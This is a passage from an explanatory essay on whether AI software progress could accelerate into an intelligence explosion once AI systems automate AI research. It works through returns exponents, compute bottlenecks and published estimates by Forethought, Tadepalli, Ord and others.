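
Such a trial would also help settle how to combine compute and labour into one measure of input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu find opposite answers under two assumptions. In their basic model, compute and labour are good substitutes, so a team with less compute can make up for it with more labour. When they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the two become strong complements, so more of one achieves little without more of the other. They say the available data on research compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomised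 trials.

The estimate of r depends on how research combines staff and compute. If OpenAI's research needs them in fixed proportions, progress depends on whichever is scarcer. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates then imply an r of about 1.3 if staff are scarcer and 0.85 if compute is. Ho and Whitfill instead give compute two-thirds of the weight, which yields an r of 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well algorithms discovered in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually do work well, a shortage of compute matters less. The same tests could measure how an algorithm's advantage changes with scale. Analysts could then subtract the gains from scaling up old ideas before estimating r.

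Only a few companies can afford to run these experiments at the scale of the largest models, and Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the question by themselves. They also suggest checking whether progress mostly comes from the companies with the most compute or follows particular researchers from place to place.

None of the proposals directly tests whether a breakthrough changes r. A more direct experiment would randomly assign similar teams, with equal staff and compute, to improve either an older architecture, such as the LSTM, or a Transformer, and record how much research each successive doubling of efficiency takes. If every doubling takes half as much work with the Transformer, the breakthrough raised θ. If the work needed rises more slowly from one doubling to the next than it does with the older architecture, the breakthrough lowered β.

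Human researchers would find it hard to take part fairly, because they already know which improvements to the Transformer worked. AI agents would have the same problem unless developers removed that knowledge from their training data. The teams would also need to achieve several doublings, and they might run out of improvements to find in small experiments before then.

Better company records would avoid these problems. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI developers to report key facts about their research. They note that estimating r requires knowing how companies divide research spending, mainly among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. If companies reported these amounts every year, along with consistent measures of efficiency, analysts could at least compare the years before and after the next breakthrough using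 the same data. Reporting would have to start well before the breakthrough, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier data from public information.

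## What changes when AI systems do the research?

As long as people do the research, an error in the returns exponent, r, leads to a proportional error in the long-run growth rate. If r is 1.2 instead of 0.8, software eventually improves 50% faster. Once AI systems do the research, the same difference could determine whether progress keeps accelerating on its own or gradually fades.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its AI systems complete 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in 2026. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. If expert-level AI researchers need about as much computing power as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least a few million top human researchers, while the leading companies now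 employ thousands.

### When better software supplies the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so research input rises in proportion to the software level:

E = cA

The constant c depends on the number of chips and on how much research each can do when A is 1. Putting cA in place of E in the Jones law gives:

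(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ = θc^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A and constants. As software improves, it rises if λ is greater than β (r > 1), stays constant if r = 1, and falls if r < 1.

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose a developer doubles its AI workforce once by doubling its chips. In the long run, this raises the software level by r doublings. The better software adds r more doublings to the AI workforce, which eventually produces another r² doublings of software, and so on. With r = 0.8, the software gains add up to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 doublings. With r at 1 or above, the total has no limit.

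The earlier worked example shows how much more a change in the exponent matters under these conditions. Suppose λ is 0.6 and software is improving by 74% a year when AI systems take over the research. To isolate the effect of the exponent, assume the takeover doesn't immediately change the pace. These calculations are illustrative, not published forecasts.

| Years after AI takes over | Software level with β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) | Software level with β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | Lead |
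|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 57 | 3,250 | 57 |
| 15 | 221 | 55 million | 250,000 |

With human researchers, the same fall in β produced only a 7.2-fold lead after ten years. When AI systems do the research, growth with the higher β slows from 74% to 35% a year over the decade, while growth with the lower β keeps accelerating. Even with AI researchers, the two paths are hard to tell apart for the first two years.

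With the lower β, the equation gives an infinite software level after 18 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He treats the date as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before then.

### The tenfold jump again

With human researchers, a tenfold jump that used up later ideas cut the growth rate by a factor of 5.6, because research became harder while the workforce stayed the same. If AI systems do the research, the jump also gives the field ten times as much research input, which by itself would make progress 4.0 times as fast (10^0.6). Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 0.71 at r = 0.8, and by 1.26 at r = 1.2, where the difficulty rises less.

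If the jump is a windfall, research gets no harder, so only the larger workforce affects growth. Growth immediately becomes about four times as fast, whatever the value of r. The table gives the author's own calculations for all these cases, with λ at 0.6.

| Who does the research, and type of tenfold jump | Growth rate multiplied by, r = 0.8 | Growth rate multiplied by, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People, ideas brought forward | 0.18 | 0.32 |
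| AI systems, ideas brought forward | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| People, windfall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI systems, windfall | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Bringing ideas forward also has a more lasting effect when AI systems do the research. With human researchers, the head start shrank from about four years to two months within a decade. With AI researchers, the workforce jumps along with the software, so the field moves straight to a later point on its growth path. At r = 0.8, it stays five years ahead permanently. The tenfold lead in software still shrinks because growth is slowing, but after ten years it is 3.9-fold, compared with 1.1-fold in the human case.

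A windfall has a much larger effect when AI systems do the research. At r = 0.8, the lead grows from tenfold to about 3,000-fold after ten years, although growth still slows. At r = 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 4.5 years instead of 18. A breakthrough could therefore make progress much faster for years without changing the exponent.

These results assume that software that is ten times better also lets the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers. More efficient training doesn't guarantee this, because training happens once per model, whereas AI researchers need compute for as long as they work. A design that uses fewer parameters for each piece of text lets the same chips run more copies, but a method that only keeps chips busier during training does not.

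Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency usually makes models two to four times cheaper to run. By that estimate, a tenfold gain would make them about three to ten times cheaper. At the low end, the AI workforce grows only 3.2-fold, which doubles the rate of progress. If the breakthrough also uses up ideas that would have come later, the rate instead falls to 35% of its old level at r = 0.8 and 63% at r = 1.2. Progress would then slow at first even in a field where r appears to be above the threshold.

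A developer could also move chips from training to running AI researchers, but only once. If it used half its chips for each, a tenfold cut in the compute needed for training would let it run 1.9 times as many researchers. It could instead keep using the same amount of compute for training and build a more capable model, which might do better research even if it took as much compute to run.

### How fast could progress become?

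Forethought's model starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much cognitive labour, but progress speeds up by less than that because the compute for experiments stays the same and the copies partly duplicate one another's work.

One of Forethought's calculations gives labour an exponent of 0.5 because research also needs experiments. If AI systems think 30 times as fast, progress speeds up 5.5-fold (30^0.5). Having 30 times as many copies multiplies this by only 2.8, because λ is 0.6 (30^(0.5 × 0.6)). Together they give a 15-fold speed-up. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because earlier AI systems may already have made some of the gains.

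After this first jump, r determines whether progress speeds up further. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Here r counts only the returns to cognitive labour, because the stock of chips is fixed. The median corresponds to a β of 0.25 and an ordinary λ/β of 2.4, which the exponent on labour halves to 1.2.

| Step in Forethought's estimate | r after the step |
|---|---|
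| Start from efficiency gains in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pre-training | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| Allow for no new, larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easier gains being used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment changes r by at least 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 the breakthrough adds in the worked example. Most of the adjustments are judgements, so the median is weak evidence that r is above the threshold.

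Even at that median, with r fixed at 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. In the model, r falls as software approaches its ceiling, and it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to get there. Most of the speed-up in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump in research labour. Chan and colleagues give an example in which the pace rises tenfold within about 1.5 years, but they assume that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and that no other bottleneck appears.

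The ceiling is the most speculative part of Forethought's model. Forethought assumes that the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. A human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. After allowing for uncertainty, Forethought estimates this gain at between 100-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

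Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond human learning. For example, people don't live long enough to take in as much data as their brains might be able to use, and much of what they learn has nothing to do with their work. An AI system could spend all its training on relevant, carefully prepared material. Forethought acknowledges that some of these gains may overlap, and that the total would be far larger than any past gain in training efficiency.

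Forethought then ran many simulations with different values for these quantities. In about 60% of them, software alone compressed at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and in about 20% it compressed at least ten. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so software must make six years of its own progress to produce three years of overall progress. Three years is the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT's original model and o3.

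In the model, making 30 years of progress in one year is almost impossible. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 30 years of progress would require a gain of 30 orders of magnitude, far above the model's highest ceiling of 16. Forethought therefore thinks such a speed-up would need a major paradigm shift that allowed great progress without a large increase in effective compute. The simulations include neither such a shift nor the possibility that the current paradigm stops producing gains soon after AI takes over the research, so they probably understate the chances of both very fast and very slow progress.

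### A paradigm that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that such a shift is likely to come from outside language models. He thinks a new paradigm could go from its first impressive results to superhuman ability with little compute and little further research. If so, developers would not need many AI researchers to make the last improvements, because few would be left to make.

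This claim could hold even if r is low. The returns exponent describes how difficulty rises over a long series of improvements. If only a few steps separate the first useful system from a superhuman one, a small team could complete them even in a field with a large β. Estimates of r for language models would also be weak evidence about the new paradigm, which would have its own stock of ideas.

Human learning provides some support for the claim about compute. If Forethought's estimates are right, a person becomes an expert using about a ten-thousandth of the compute it would take to train the first automated AI researcher. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person could close that gap without more chips.

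But the gap is mainly in training. The same calculation assumes that the AI researcher already uses compute as efficiently as a human expert while working. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person therefore wouldn't let the developer run 10,000 times as many researchers. For research to speed up that much, the new paradigm would also have to reduce the compute needed to run each researcher, or make each one much more capable.

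Brains are also very different hardware from computer chips. Evolution developed the brain's learning method and its physical structure together, whereas researchers would have to fit a new method to existing chips. The same method might need much more compute on chips than in a brain. But computers can do things that brains cannot, such as copying the same parameters into different parts of a network, so it could also need less.

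The claim that a new paradigm would need almost no further research is harder to support. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how much work it takes to find the algorithm or improve a first version. Transformers needed years of follow-up work, which makes the claim doubtful.

A single breakthrough might still produce nearly all the possible progress in AI at once, as the search-tree methods of 1971 did on their problem. But that problem was precisely defined, and a mathematician could prove how well a new method worked. General intelligence is much broader, and developers would still have to train and test systems on many kinds of work.

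A lack of data could also slow a new paradigm. Ord notes that existing training data leaves out much information about some fields, especially knowledge that people don't put into words. A very efficient learner might need fewer examples, but it couldn't learn facts it had no way to observe. Byrnes's scenario is possible, but no previous AI breakthrough is similar enough to use for estimating its probability.

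### More researchers or a wider range of work?

In the equation E = cA, a million weak researchers are equivalent to a smaller number of excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, rejects this assumption and divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one cannot easily make up for a shortage on another.

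If AI can write code but can't choose research directions, cheaper coding helps only until the choice of directions holds everything up. With unlimited AI labour, Tadepalli's formula gives a maximum research output, compared with people working alone, of:

(1 / share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. At his main value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output at most 5.9-fold. If it could do 90% of them, the maximum would be about 370-fold.

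The gains from wider capability without better efficiency are also limited, because the same chips then have to cover more tasks. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to a few example cases and shows total research output relative to that of people working alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the human workforce | AI labour worth 100 times the human workforce |
|---|---|---|
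| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 |

The effect of a breakthrough on research depends partly on how much of the work AI can already do. If AI can do 50% of the work, a tenfold rise in efficiency increases research output by less than a third, but if it can do 90%, the same rise increases output about sixfold.

For progress to keep accelerating, both capability and efficiency must improve fast enough to offset rising difficulty. If η is the percentage rise in efficiency and μ the percentage fall in the human-only share when the technology level rises by 1%, the two conditions are:

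- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first condition is the earlier threshold with η added, which is why the distinction between training and running costs matters. If running costs improve only half as fast as the technology level in percentage terms, η is 0.5 and λ/β must be above 2. The second condition is needed because humans still do some tasks in this model, however advanced the technology becomes.

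Tadepalli estimates both returns by comparing growth rates. For efficiency, he gives most weight to the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test with open models. After removing gains from better hardware, that cost fell about 3.2-fold a year. He combines this with three estimates based on training, divides by the growth of laboratory staff, and gets efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

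Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do tasks up to that length. He fits a Pareto tail to the lengths of METR's tasks and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work-hours. After subtracting progress from extra training compute, he estimates capability returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, not to represent a forecast, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the more likely bottleneck. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

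The capability result is less certain than its high central value suggests. The main estimate of the Pareto tail relies on only the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they may be easier to automate than the parts of research where success is hard to judge.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as efficiency. From one of the four sources for the efficiency estimate, the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, Tadepalli uses only the gains that don't depend on scale. Those gains were about 9% a year, far below the other estimates. This figure might be the right one for an explosion, because developers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep raising efficiency just by scaling up old ideas. If so, efficiency returns would be only about 0.1. But the figure is probably too low, because it leaves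 out many improvements in data and later training.

A breakthrough could make AI more efficient, for example by making existing models cheaper to run, or more capable, for example by letting AI plan research for the first time. Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI can already do as an efficiency gain, even if the work costs the same. On that definition, an AI that became much better than people at choosing experiments would be more efficient, although most people would call it more capable.

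Reasoning models probably made AI able to do some longer tasks and better at some existing ones. But they write much more text, so their efficiency gain is smaller than the improvement in their scores. A future breakthrough of this kind might automate more kinds of work without relieving the shortage of AI labour.

A one-time gain in efficiency or capability can raise research output considerably, as the illustrative table shows, but it leaves both returns unchanged. To move the field across the threshold, a breakthrough has to make efficiency or capability improve faster relative to research difficulty. If efficiency is the bottleneck, faster growth in capability won't be enough.

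### Waiting for experiments

More AI researchers might also run out of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* works out how the threshold changes with the ease of replacing experiment compute with labour. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

| How easily labour can replace experiment compute | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|
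| Easily | λ > β |
| Moderately, with labour having a constant share in research | λ × labour's share > β |
| With difficulty | β < 0 |

The last condition, a negative β, is very demanding. It means that each improvement makes the next percentage improvement easier, so even a constant number of human researchers would produce accelerating progress. There is no evidence of this in the record of AI or other fields. So if labour can't replace experiments, an ordinary fall in β from 0.75 to 0.5 wouldn't cause an explosion.

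Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates point to the first and last rows. Their basic model put the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, and any value above 1 means that labour can replace compute fairly easily. The version in which experiments must grow with the largest models gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions.

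The study had only 27 observations, from four AI companies. It also assumed that the ratio of research compute to training compute was one to three for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but a large change over time could make both results wrong.

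More efficient training may not ease this bottleneck if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The number of experiments possible at that scale depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, and more efficient training doesn't change that ratio.

Learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments would help more. If an experiment a thousandth of the size were enough, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The bottleneck would keep easing only if the predictions kept improving.

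### The time each improvement takes

Even with plenty of compute, AI researchers have to wait for each new system before they can use it to make the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. The Jones law leaves out this delay, so every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce more. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

Ord shows that the software level can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. For example, if successive generations took two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many generations would take four years in total. If each generation took at least a week, there could be at most 52 a year, so the software level would remain finite however large each improvement was.

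Progress could still be very fast. If every generation took a month and made software twice as good, software would improve about 4,000-fold a year, though the growth rate would stay constant. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI shortens the cycle, settle at a high machine-driven rate, and finally slow as software approaches its limits.

A breakthrough that cuts training compute tenfold could shorten a three-month run to about nine days if the developer trained the same model on the same chips. But the developer would give up the better model it could have trained in the full three months. Forethought tested a simplified version of this choice by using some software gains to shorten training whenever progress accelerated. The results hardly changed, partly because progress in most of its simulations didn't accelerate enough to require extremely short training runs.

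Developers may also be able to avoid complete retraining by improving a model several times after pre-training or giving it better tools. These cycles can be much faster, but Ord expects their gains to run out unless other parts of the system improve too.

His analysis also implies that even a precise estimate of r above 1 would describe only the range of progress that researchers had observed. A field's growth could accelerate for several years without being on a path to infinity, because the relationship between A and its growth rate might change later.

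### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether current AI systems help research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply together the returns exponent r, the increase in research effort from better AI, and the increase in AI capabilities from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

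On their calibration, a one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach the threshold. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The feedback therefore still appears too weak, although the estimate is rough and the gain has recently been rising. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI research has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

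Because r is one of the three quantities, a breakthrough that raised it would lower the productivity gain needed from AI. By a rough calculation from the published figures, r would have to be about 60% higher for the present 9% gain to be enough. This is close to the increase from 0.8 to 1.2 in the worked example, so a change in r could matter well before AI systems do all the research.

But a breakthrough in one part of AI development could create a short burst that looks like lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts, and AI finds a way to make one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other part still costs the same. Further progress on the first part would then save almost nothing.

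Some researchers expect larger gains where AI can check its results cheaply, such as making existing calculations run faster. Some of these tasks have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential speed, perfect optimisation can only double the program's speed. Testing new architectures is slower and more expensive, but it may offer much more room for improvement. The faster growth would end unless AI also became good at testing new architectures.
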